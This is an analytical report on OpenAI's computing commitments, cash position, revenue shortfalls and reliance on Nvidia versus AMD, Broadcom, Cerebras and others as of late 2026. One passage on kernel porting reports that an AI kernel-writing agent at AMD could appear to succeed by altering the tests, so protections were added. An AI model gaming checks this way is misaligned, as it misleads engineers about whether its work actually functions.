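In November 2025, Sam Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI reduced its published spending plan in February 2026, telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. In July it raised its infrastructure budget for the same period to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI flambe* (Rochefort, 2026).

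OpenAI gave an even higher figure in a presentation it prepared that month for a computing deal: $856 billion for computing and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the February figure may have covered fewer kinds of spending, so part of the increase could come from a change in definition. The cut from $1.4 trillion is also uncertain, because the two figures cover different periods.

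These figures are a mixture of plans and contracts. In December *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's computing commitments through the end of the decade at about $750 billion, as 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, reported. OpenAI's contracts with published values come to a similar total:

- $300 billion with Oracle for 4.5 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Market slumps as OpenAI reportedly misses internal targets for active users*
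- $250 billion with Microsoft
- $138 billion with Amazon
- More than $20 billion with Cerebras

Together these deals are worth at least $708 billion, but some payments are due after 2030. Only a small part of the sum is for chips that compete with Nvidia's. The list leaves out the AMD and Broadcom deals, whose prices are secret.

OpenAI's plan also looks too small for the capacity it has announced. The Nvidia letter of intent and the AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras agreements total 26.75 GW, which would cost about $1.6 trillion at Nvidia's estimate of $60 billion for a 1 GW data center. That is nearly twice the $856 billion in the July presentation. OpenAI doesn't have to pay all of this by 2030, because it rents much of its capacity and pays over many years. But it would have trouble taking every gigawatt on schedule without spending more than planned or having others finance more of it.

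### What OpenAI earns, loses and holds

OpenAI has enough cash for now. It told the *Journal* that it held more than $130 billion at the end of September, 박 reported. The investments from Amazon and Nvidia equal about three fifths of that.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $13 billion |
| Revenue forecast for 2026 (July presentation) | About $36 billion |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion |
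| Adjusted operating loss in the third quarter | $10.9 billion |
| Annualized revenue at the end of November | About $50 billion |
| Cash at the end of September | More than $130 billion |
| Expected cash shortfall, 2026 through 2030 (July presentation) | $278 billion |
| Revenue forecast for 2030 (July presentation) | $350 billion |

The third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, the figure the *Financial Times* used, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). The lower figure is more useful for judging whether OpenAI can pay its suppliers, because paying staff in shares uses no cash, but neither figure measures cash spent. If OpenAI did use cash at the rate of the lower figure, $130 billion would last about three years.

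That estimate is probably too generous, because most of the computing OpenAI has ordered has not arrived. OpenAI owes little for the Ohio campus, the AMD racks or most of the Cerebras machines until they are ready, so its costs will rise as they come into use.

OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in from 2026 through 2030. It had already spent some of that by September, so the $130 billion should cover at least 47 percent of what remains. Even if everything went as planned, OpenAI would have to raise up to about $148 billion more.

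The cash shortfall is much smaller than the $856 billion of spending partly because OpenAI expects to cover much of that spending with revenue. Stan also points out that partners finance a large part of the construction, though OpenAI still has to pay to use what they build. In Ohio, for instance, SB Energy will pay for the buildings, and OpenAI will pay rent for 20 years, long after the forecast ends.

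The plan also requires OpenAI's revenue to grow about 77 percent a year, from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If 2030 revenue came in 20 percent below the target, OpenAI would be $70 billion short in that year alone, which is more than half of its present cash.

### The worries of December 2026

People inside OpenAI had doubts about its spending well before December. In the spring, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had told colleagues she was worried about paying for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough, according to Capital Brief's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors*. OpenAI dismissed the report as "prime clickbait" and said it was "firing on all cylinders", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait. The market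 disagreed*.

The strong third quarter seemed to support OpenAI's answer. But in October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Annualized revenue estimates a full year's sales from a recent period, and OpenAI's figure includes a projection of how much customers will use its products. The correction made investors more suspicious of OpenAI's figures.

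On 3 December the *Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its target for the fourth quarter. Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as the company hoped, and its newest model, GPT-6.2, had sold poorly.

At that rate OpenAI would earn about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter. It earned about $17 billion in the second and third quarters together, so it could still come close to its July forecast of $36 billion for the year. The bigger concern is the lack of growth, because OpenAI needs to grow by 77 percent a year and can't do that if its revenue often stays flat for two months at a time.

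OpenAI said it was still in the early stages of realizing the technology's economic potential, and pointed to new opportunities in cybersecurity and to ChatGPT's advertising business. Advertising was growing quickly and had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, but that was still only about 6 percent of the total.

Investors were already becoming harder to persuade. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by early December (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

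OpenAI is not yet short of money. The missing $9 billion is less than a tenth of its cash, and the valuation is far above February's $730 billion. But OpenAI will need much larger sums before 2030, and it had been counting on a stock market listing, which it has put off until 2027. The weak response may also partly reflect the wider market. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described broader doubt about whether AI could produce enough profit to justify the spending on chips and data centers.

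### What OpenAI could delay or drop

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told City AM that without faster growth OpenAI's contracts would become "the most expensive fixed-cost bet in technology history". Some of the costs are not fixed, however.

| Supplier | What OpenAI appears bound to take | What it appears free to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 750 MW | The option on 1.25 GW |
| AMD | The first gigawatt | The other 5 GW |
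| Broadcom | 1.3 GW in 2027 | Up to 8.7 GW |
| Nvidia | Existing orders and cloud contracts; Ohio leases once they take effect | Any part of the 12 GW without a binding order |
| Amazon | $138 billion of services, on secret terms | Unknown |

OpenAI can apparently drop 5 GW of its AMD order without a penalty, but it would give up AMD shares worth an average of about $12 billion per gigawatt at the December price. That is a strong reason to keep buying AMD's chips even when money is short. The incentive would weaken if AMD's shares fell sharply, because the price targets would then be harder to reach.

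OpenAI has much less reason to use its Cerebras option. If the shares are spread evenly across the capacity, the extra 1.25 GW would earn OpenAI about 14.6 million shares, worth $1.5 billion in December. That capacity would cost about $33 billion at the price of the first 750 MW, so OpenAI would have to want the fast computing for its own sake.

OpenAI could also easily shrink its Broadcom order after 2027, but it would then have fewer chips over which to spread its design costs. If Jalapeño costs less to run than the alternatives, OpenAI would be cutting the chips that are cheapest to run first.

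Even firm commitments can be postponed. OpenAI generally pays for rented capacity only once it is available, so when a supplier is late, OpenAI keeps its cash for longer. A supplier may also agree to a later date rather than sue a large customer. Paying later would help OpenAI get through a slow year but wouldn't close a lasting gap between its revenue and its costs.

### What a cut would do to Cerebras and Nvidia

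Cerebras depends on OpenAI more for future sales than for current ones. Prior reported that OpenAI accounted for 34 percent of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue, or about $72 million. At the contract price, that would pay for an average of 43 MW, or 65 MW if the quarter's entire warrant charge is added back. This suggests OpenAI was using well under the 100 MW that Cerebras's total cloud revenue would allow.

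Most of the growth that Cerebras has promised depends on the rest of the 750 MW. Analysts expect its revenue to rise from about $950 million in 2026 to roughly $3 billion in 2027. If OpenAI delayed its next few hundred megawatts, Cerebras could fall far short of that forecast while still paying for the data centers it had leased. Raising money would also be harder, with its shares 73 percent below their peak.

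Cerebras has some protection because the take-or-pay clause would give it a strong legal claim. Its other customers, Amazon, Oracle and apparently Microsoft, might also take some of the machines, but a company of Cerebras's size would find it difficult to replace an order of more than $20 billion.

Nvidia would have much less trouble finding other buyers. At $40 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 12 GW would bring Nvidia an average of about $24 billion a quarter over five years, equal to 22 percent of its latest quarterly data center revenue. The real share is probably lower, because some of those systems are already in place. Nvidia expects to be short of supply until at least January 2028, so if OpenAI cut its orders before then, other customers could take most of the chips.

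Some of Nvidia's risk comes from its role as an investor and guarantor. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose most of its $30 billion stake, and from 2028 it might have to pay OpenAI's rent and electricity bills in Ohio. The most it could owe for those bills, $105 billion, is about twice its operating cash flow in the quarter to April 2026. Nvidia could survive that, but finding new tenants would be much harder if OpenAI had failed because demand for AI was falling everywhere.

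Oracle may be in a worse position than either company. The credit rating agency S&P estimated earlier in 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's backlog, which has since grown to $664 billion. Oracle has to build data centers before OpenAI pays to use them, and much of what it buys for them comes from Nvidia. If OpenAI ran short of money, Oracle might cut its orders, so Nvidia could lose sales even where OpenAI isn't its direct customer.

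## How far the portfolio reduces dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia accounts for 37 percent of the capacity in OpenAI's four main chip announcements, but it probably still provided about 80 percent or more of the capacity OpenAI was running in December 2026.

### Announced capacity

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of the total and adding up the results:

concentration index = (share of supplier 1)² + (share of supplier 2)² + ...

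The Herfindahl index, the sum of the suppliers' squared shares, is 1 for a single supplier and 0.25 for four equal ones. OpenAI has announced 10 GW from Nvidia, 10 GW from Broadcom, 6 GW from AMD and 0.75 GW from Cerebras. These are about 37, 37, 22 and 3 percent of the total, which gives an index of 0.33, the same as for three equal suppliers. Cerebras hardly affects the result, since the index would be 0.35 without it.

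Amazon's 2 GW of Trainium lowers Nvidia's share to 35 percent and the index to 0.29. Amazon's other large contract covers Nvidia GPUs, so it adds no new chip designer. OpenAI's planned purchase of Google's TPUs could lower the index further, but no capacity figure is public, and Kitson reported that the financial terms were confidential.

These results depend heavily on Broadcom. If OpenAI took only the 1.3 GW of custom chips due in 2027, Nvidia's share among the four suppliers would be 55 percent and the index would be 0.42.

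### Firm contracts and running machines

OpenAI's firm commitments to other suppliers total about 5 GW, made up of 1 GW from AMD, 1.3 GW from Broadcom, 0.75 GW from Cerebras and 2 GW from Amazon. This assumes that the Amazon contract, whose terms are secret, makes all 2 GW binding. Nvidia hasn't said how much of OpenAI's 12 GW of existing and planned Nvidia capacity is firm. A cautious count would include only the 1.9 GW that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 and the first 4.25 GW in Ohio, where the leases have yet to take effect. On that count, Nvidia's share of the firm total is 55 percent, rising to 70 percent if all 12 GW is firm.

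The 1.9 GW figure comes from OpenAI's disclosures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats essentially all of it as Nvidia hardware, assuming that none of OpenAI's other chip deals had reached significant scale by then.

No one appears to have published a breakdown of OpenAI's computing capacity by chip for 2026, so any figure for December is a rough estimate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If its power capacity also tripled, as it did in each of the previous two years, it would reach about 5.7 GW. If AMD's chips made up 0.5 GW of that by December, Trainium 0.5 GW and Cerebras's wafers 0.15 GW, Nvidia would still supply the remaining 80 percent or so. The AMD and Cerebras figures are generous given those companies' sales, and the Trainium figure is a guess.

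| What is counted | Nvidia's share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements by Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Cerebras | 37% | 0.33 |
| The same, plus Amazon's Trainium | 35% | 0.29 |
| Commitments that appear firm | 55% to 70% | 0.36 to 0.52 |
| Running at the end of 2025 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 1 |
| Running in December 2026 (rough estimate) | About 80% or more | About 0.65 or more |

Nvidia's share should fall as OpenAI's custom chips arrive. Sina's *OpenAI拟在软银系数据中心部署300兆瓦自研芯片，加速摆脱英伟达依赖！* (2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 MW of its custom Jalapeño chips at a data center owned by SB Energy. That would be roughly 240,000 chips, nearly a quarter of the amount planned for 2027.

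The index treats every gigawatt as interchangeable, so it overstates how much the portfolio reduces dependence on Nvidia. An index for training alone would probably still be close to 1, because OpenAI does not appear to have trained a major model on anything but Nvidia's chips.

### What other suppliers could replace

OpenAI could depend on Nvidia for supply, for software or for an acceptable price, and another supplier doesn't necessarily help with all of these.

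If Nvidia stopped delivering chips tomorrow, OpenAI could keep using the ones it already has, but its computing capacity would grow more slowly. Nvidia's 12 GW includes deployments through 2030, so OpenAI expects about 2 GW of new Nvidia systems a year. AMD's planned deployments for all customers in 2027 total roughly 3 GW. To replace one year of Nvidia's deliveries, OpenAI would need about two thirds of AMD's output, most of which AMD has presumably promised to other customers.

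Chips that only run inference can help with training indirectly. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If Jalapeño took over some of the inference, OpenAI could use the freed GPUs for training. Those GPUs would be more useful in large, tightly connected groups than scattered across many sites.

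A second supplier is most useful when its problems have different causes from the first's. For example, Shan, Nishball and Xie explain in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (2026) that Nvidia raised the speed it required from Vera Rubin's high-bandwidth memory to about 40 percent above that of the memory in AMD's MI455X. Memory makers had to rework their chips, which delayed Rubin. AMD didn't need the faster memory because it gets its bandwidth from 12 slower stacks per GPU, where Nvidia uses 8.

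Production of AMD's Helios racks was starting slowly in July, partly because signals between the chips were too weak. Each rack needed more than 550 extra chips to restore the signals, along with many cables that could fail during assembly. Nvidia had already removed most such cables from its Vera Rubin design. AMD was shipping Helios in volume by the end of September, but the problems Shan and colleagues describe show why OpenAI couldn't count on AMD to be on time whenever Nvidia was late.

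### Bottlenecks that the suppliers share

All five kinds of chip come from TSMC's factories.

| Chip | TSMC process | High-bandwidth memory per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 3 nm | 288 GB |
| AMD MI455X | 2 nm, with some parts on 3 nm | 432 GB |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 3 nm | 216 GB |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 3 nm | 144 GB |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 5 nm | None |

The different processes give OpenAI a little protection. A shortage on TSMC's 3-nanometer lines would hurt Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI's own chip most and leave Cerebras largely unaffected. But if an earthquake or a conflict over Taiwan shut down TSMC's factories there, none of the five could replace another. Moving a design to a different manufacturer means redoing much of the physical layout and testing it again, which can take more than a year.

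Packaging is another constraint. AMD and Nvidia both rely on a TSMC process called CoWoS to join their processors to high-bandwidth memory. Shan and colleagues describe the MI455X as the largest module of its type in production. It covers 5.5 times the area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. When AMD and Nvidia are both short of packaging, an order placed with one may take capacity from the other.

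Buying from AMD can make a memory shortage worse, since each MI455X needs 50 percent more high-bandwidth memory than a Rubin GPU. AMD has also dropped a plan to give each GPU up to a terabyte of slower, secondary memory, and Shan and colleagues think this was because supply was tight. Only Cerebras's wafers would be unaffected by such a shortage, but they are a small part of what OpenAI has ordered.

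AMD's Helios racks and OpenAI's custom chip, Jalapeño, also share a supplier in Broadcom. Each Helios rack uses 12 Broadcom switches to connect its GPUs, and Shan and colleagues say AMD had no other choice for a switch of that speed. Jalapeño uses Broadcom's networking chips too. The AMD and Broadcom agreements make up 60 percent of the capacity in the four announcements, so a problem with Broadcom's switches could delay more of OpenAI's planned computing than a problem at Nvidia could.

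Every supplier's chips also need power and data center space, and some sites, including the Ohio campus, are effectively closed to Nvidia's competitors. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) argue in *TPUv7* that smaller cloud companies in which Nvidia has invested, including CoreWeave, have a strong incentive not to install competing chips. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI had committed $22.4 billion to CoreWeave by September 2025. OpenAI may therefore need a new site as well as a new chip to move work away from Nvidia.

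| Disruption | How much OpenAI's other suppliers would help |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's next generation is late | They could take over some inference, up to the capacity they had already delivered |
| Nvidia raises its prices | OpenAI could shift future orders, but not quickly |
| A fault affects one type of Nvidia system | Models already adapted to other chips could keep running |
| High-bandwidth memory runs short | Only Cerebras avoids the problem |
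| TSMC halts production | Existing machines keep running, but new chips stop arriving from all five |
| New power connections are late | Very little, although chips that do more work per watt would make better use of existing sites |

### CUDA, ROCm and Triton

CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, includes an extension of the C++ programming language, a compiler and libraries of prewritten code for common calculations. A language model needs many kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. Most researchers never write one and instead describe a model in PyTorch, which selects the kernels. Nvidia's advantage is that someone has usually already written and tuned the right kernel for its chips.

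ROCm is AMD's counterpart to CUDA. It includes HIP, a way of programming GPUs in C++ that closely resembles Nvidia's. Developers can convert much CUDA code to HIP automatically, but the result may be slow until they adapt it to AMD's hardware.

Triton, which OpenAI created, lets programmers write kernels in a form of Python. *Kerncap* (2026) explains that a compiler turns each kernel into native GPU code when the program runs. Triton can also test several ways of dividing up a calculation and keep the fastest. The same kernel can run on Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so OpenAI becomes less dependent on CUDA as it writes more of its software in Triton.

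Triton code that runs on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs doesn't necessarily run well on both. *HipKittens* (2025) found that Triton's compiler managed the small, fast storage areas inside AMD's GPUs poorly and didn't always choose the best instructions for reading memory. The compiler was also slow to support new hardware features.

### Moving a model to another chip

To move a finished model from Nvidia's chips to another company's, engineers have to:

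1. Get every operation in the model to run on the new chip, and write any kernels that are missing.
2. Tune the slowest kernels to suit the chip's memory and calculating units.
3. Decide how to divide the model among several chips.
4. Check that the answers are still correct.
5. Connect the model to the software that groups requests and stores their caches, then test everything under heavy use.

The third step can be difficult. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes how Google adapted an open model, Qwen3.5, to its TPUs. Some of the model's layers store their cached data in two parts, which don't divide evenly among eight devices, so Google added a way to give each device a complete copy of those layers and its own group of users. Getting this first model to run well on Google's new software took hundreds of engineering hours.

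The fourth step matters because a badly adapted model can write fluent but wrong answers. Shan and colleagues found that a fault in AMD's software had caused DeepSeek R1 to do this under light load, and it scored zero on a test of school mathematics. AMD fixed the fault in June 2026, but the model still scored about 80 percent instead of 94 when the system handled 64 requests at once.

Some models are harder to move to other chips because their developers designed them for a particular one. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says that DeepSeek shaped parts of its model for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and that the model runs poorly on TPUs as a result. OpenAI could avoid this by designing its models for several chips from the start, but they might then run somewhat slower on each.

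### How large the software gap is

In October 2025, software for some work still ran far below the advertised speed of AMD's chips. *HipKittens* found that on AMD's MI355X, PyTorch's built-in software for one of the main calculations in training reached 259 trillion operations per second, about a tenth of the chip's advertised maximum.

Results from August 2026 are more mixed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced the benchmark used, which replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. A typical request contains about 140,000 tokens, so the benchmark tests memory and networking much harder than a short conversation would.

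SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found Nvidia's chips up to five times cheaper per token than AMD's at 150 tokens per second per user, with both running the open-source software SGLang. But a companion SemiAnalysis post with the same title reported that AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 rack at some speeds when the MI355X ran AMD's own software. Both tests used the same model, so much of AMD's disadvantage in the first test probably came from the software.

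On another model, AMD's chip fell behind Nvidia's B200 when serving many users, even though it had 50 percent more memory. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* attributed this to kernels that AMD had yet to optimize. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reported that Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs also performed poorly on a new model because no one had written suitable kernels for them.

AMD had argued in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) that the MI355X often matched or beat the GB300 when both ran in the same mode. The August tests partly support this claim, but they also show how much a customer's results depend on the software it uses.

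OpenAI is buying the newer MI455X, which uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD and its customers have had to rewrite many kernels. In July, Shan and colleagues found that the public software could run models on one machine but couldn't yet spread the largest ones efficiently across many machines. OpenAI has its own software and engineers, so it may be ahead of the public tools.

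AI is making this work much easier. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI has used Codex in a similar way for Jalapeño. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) reported that GPT-5 produced correct AMD code for only 24 percent of the PyTorch programs it was asked to translate, although about three quarters of its attempts compiled. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models are far more capable.

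Engineers still have to check the results. AMD found that its kernel-writing agent could appear to succeed by altering the tests, so it had to add protections. Even so, Shan and colleagues concluded that software was a much weaker barrier than a year earlier. Their evidence is strongest for inference. A large training run has to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and there is less public evidence that OpenAI could quickly move one to AMD.

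### Whether alternatives lower Nvidia's prices

OpenAI might get better terms from Nvidia by being able to take a large order elsewhere, even if it bought little from other suppliers.

Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had already saved about 30 percent on its whole Nvidia fleet before using any TPUs. In their view, Nvidia prefers to invest in its customers rather than openly cut prices, which would reduce its profit margin and alarm its shareholders.

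The estimate comes from their own cost model and now looks too high. Nvidia's original $100 billion plan would have returned about a quarter of what OpenAI paid for its systems, but the $30 billion stake that replaced it comes to only about 6 percent. Even the stake is a discount only if Nvidia overpaid for the shares, and Nvidia might have invested for other reasons, such as helping a large customer grow.

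The evidence that AMD gave OpenAI a discount is stronger. Shan and colleagues calculate that AMD's warrant could return up to 105 percent of what OpenAI pays if AMD's share price reaches $600 and OpenAI buys all 6 GW. The warrant would then be worth $96 billion, so their figure implies that the chips cost about $91 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. If the chips cost more, the discount is smaller. AMD was trying to win business from Nvidia, and OpenAI was well placed to ask for generous terms.

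OpenAI can also credibly threaten to move work from Nvidia's chips to Google's. Ibarra and colleagues put the cost of running Qwen3.5 with eight-bit numbers, at 100 tokens per second for each user, at 18 cents per million tokens on Google's current TPU, 22 cents on Nvidia's B200 and 28 cents on its B300. Nvidia kept its lead with four-bit numbers, which this TPU can't process directly, and its GB300 racks were also cheaper to run at some speeds.

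OpenAI is a large enough customer for Nvidia to take such a threat seriously. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia GPU, while Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million. OpenAI was therefore using up to 13 percent of all the Nvidia computing power sold by then.

Nvidia has little reason to lower its prices during the present shortage, because other customers would probably buy any chips that OpenAI turned down. OpenAI's alternatives should give it more bargaining power once the shortage ends.

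The Ohio agreement suggests that OpenAI's other suppliers already give it some bargaining power with Nvidia. Nvidia would have had less reason to ask for a campus reserved almost entirely for its own systems if OpenAI had no other source of chips. But OpenAI gave up much of its freedom to choose other chips there, so it can't use the same site to bargain with Nvidia again.

### The cost of a mixed fleet

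Each type of chip needs its own kernels, tests and specialists. If OpenAI ran five models on six types of chip, its engineers would have to maintain up to 30 combinations.

The direct cost of moving a model to another type of chip is small at OpenAI's scale. If the move took 1,000 hours at $500 an hour, it would cost $500,000, while a gigawatt of Nvidia systems costs about $40 billion. Delay is a bigger problem. Few engineers can do this work, and they could otherwise be making OpenAI's existing Nvidia systems faster. OpenAI may also have to launch a new model on one type of chip and wait weeks before it can use the others.

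A mixed fleet is also less flexible. OpenAI can move a GPU from inference to training when fewer people are using ChatGPT, but it can't do the same with Jalapeño or Cerebras's wafers. How much capacity this wastes depends on how many specialized chips OpenAI has. Suppose its inference needs vary between 3 GW at night and 4 GW during the day. It could keep 1.3 GW of Jalapeño busy all the time and use GPUs for the rest. With 3.5 GW of Jalapeño, half a gigawatt would sit idle at night, unless OpenAI used it to generate practice answers for training.

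The 1.3 GW due in 2027 should be fairly safe, but the full 10 GW is a much larger bet on inference. Cerebras's wafers serve a narrower market and could sit idle sooner. Cerebras also pairs its wafers with GPUs, but those can come from AMD as well as Nvidia, so a combined system wouldn't tie OpenAI to Nvidia.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, published by an investment firm, concluded that startups such as Cerebras were finding niches while Nvidia kept the general market. That fits OpenAI's position in 2026, although AMD also makes general-purpose GPUs. OpenAI would gain the most resilience by keeping its main models ready to run on both Nvidia's and AMD's systems, even if one were slightly cheaper.

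### Anthropic's mix of chips

Anthropic is much less dependent on Nvidia than OpenAI is. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs providing the rest. Depending on how that other half was divided, Anthropic's concentration index was between about 0.39 and 0.50, while OpenAI's was close to 1. Anthropic also trained its Opus 4.5 model on several types of chip, including TPUs, according to Patel and colleagues, so it has alternatives for training as well as inference. Cheaper chips may also have saved it money. In 2025 it reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, although OpenAI believed Anthropic had about three quarters as much power capacity by the end of the year. But Anthropic may have added much of that capacity late in the year, which could also explain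 some of the difference. Anthropic still relies heavily on Amazon and Google, which are also investors, and their chips, like Nvidia's, are made by TSMC. And when it needed more computing quickly in May 2026, it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity that included more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.
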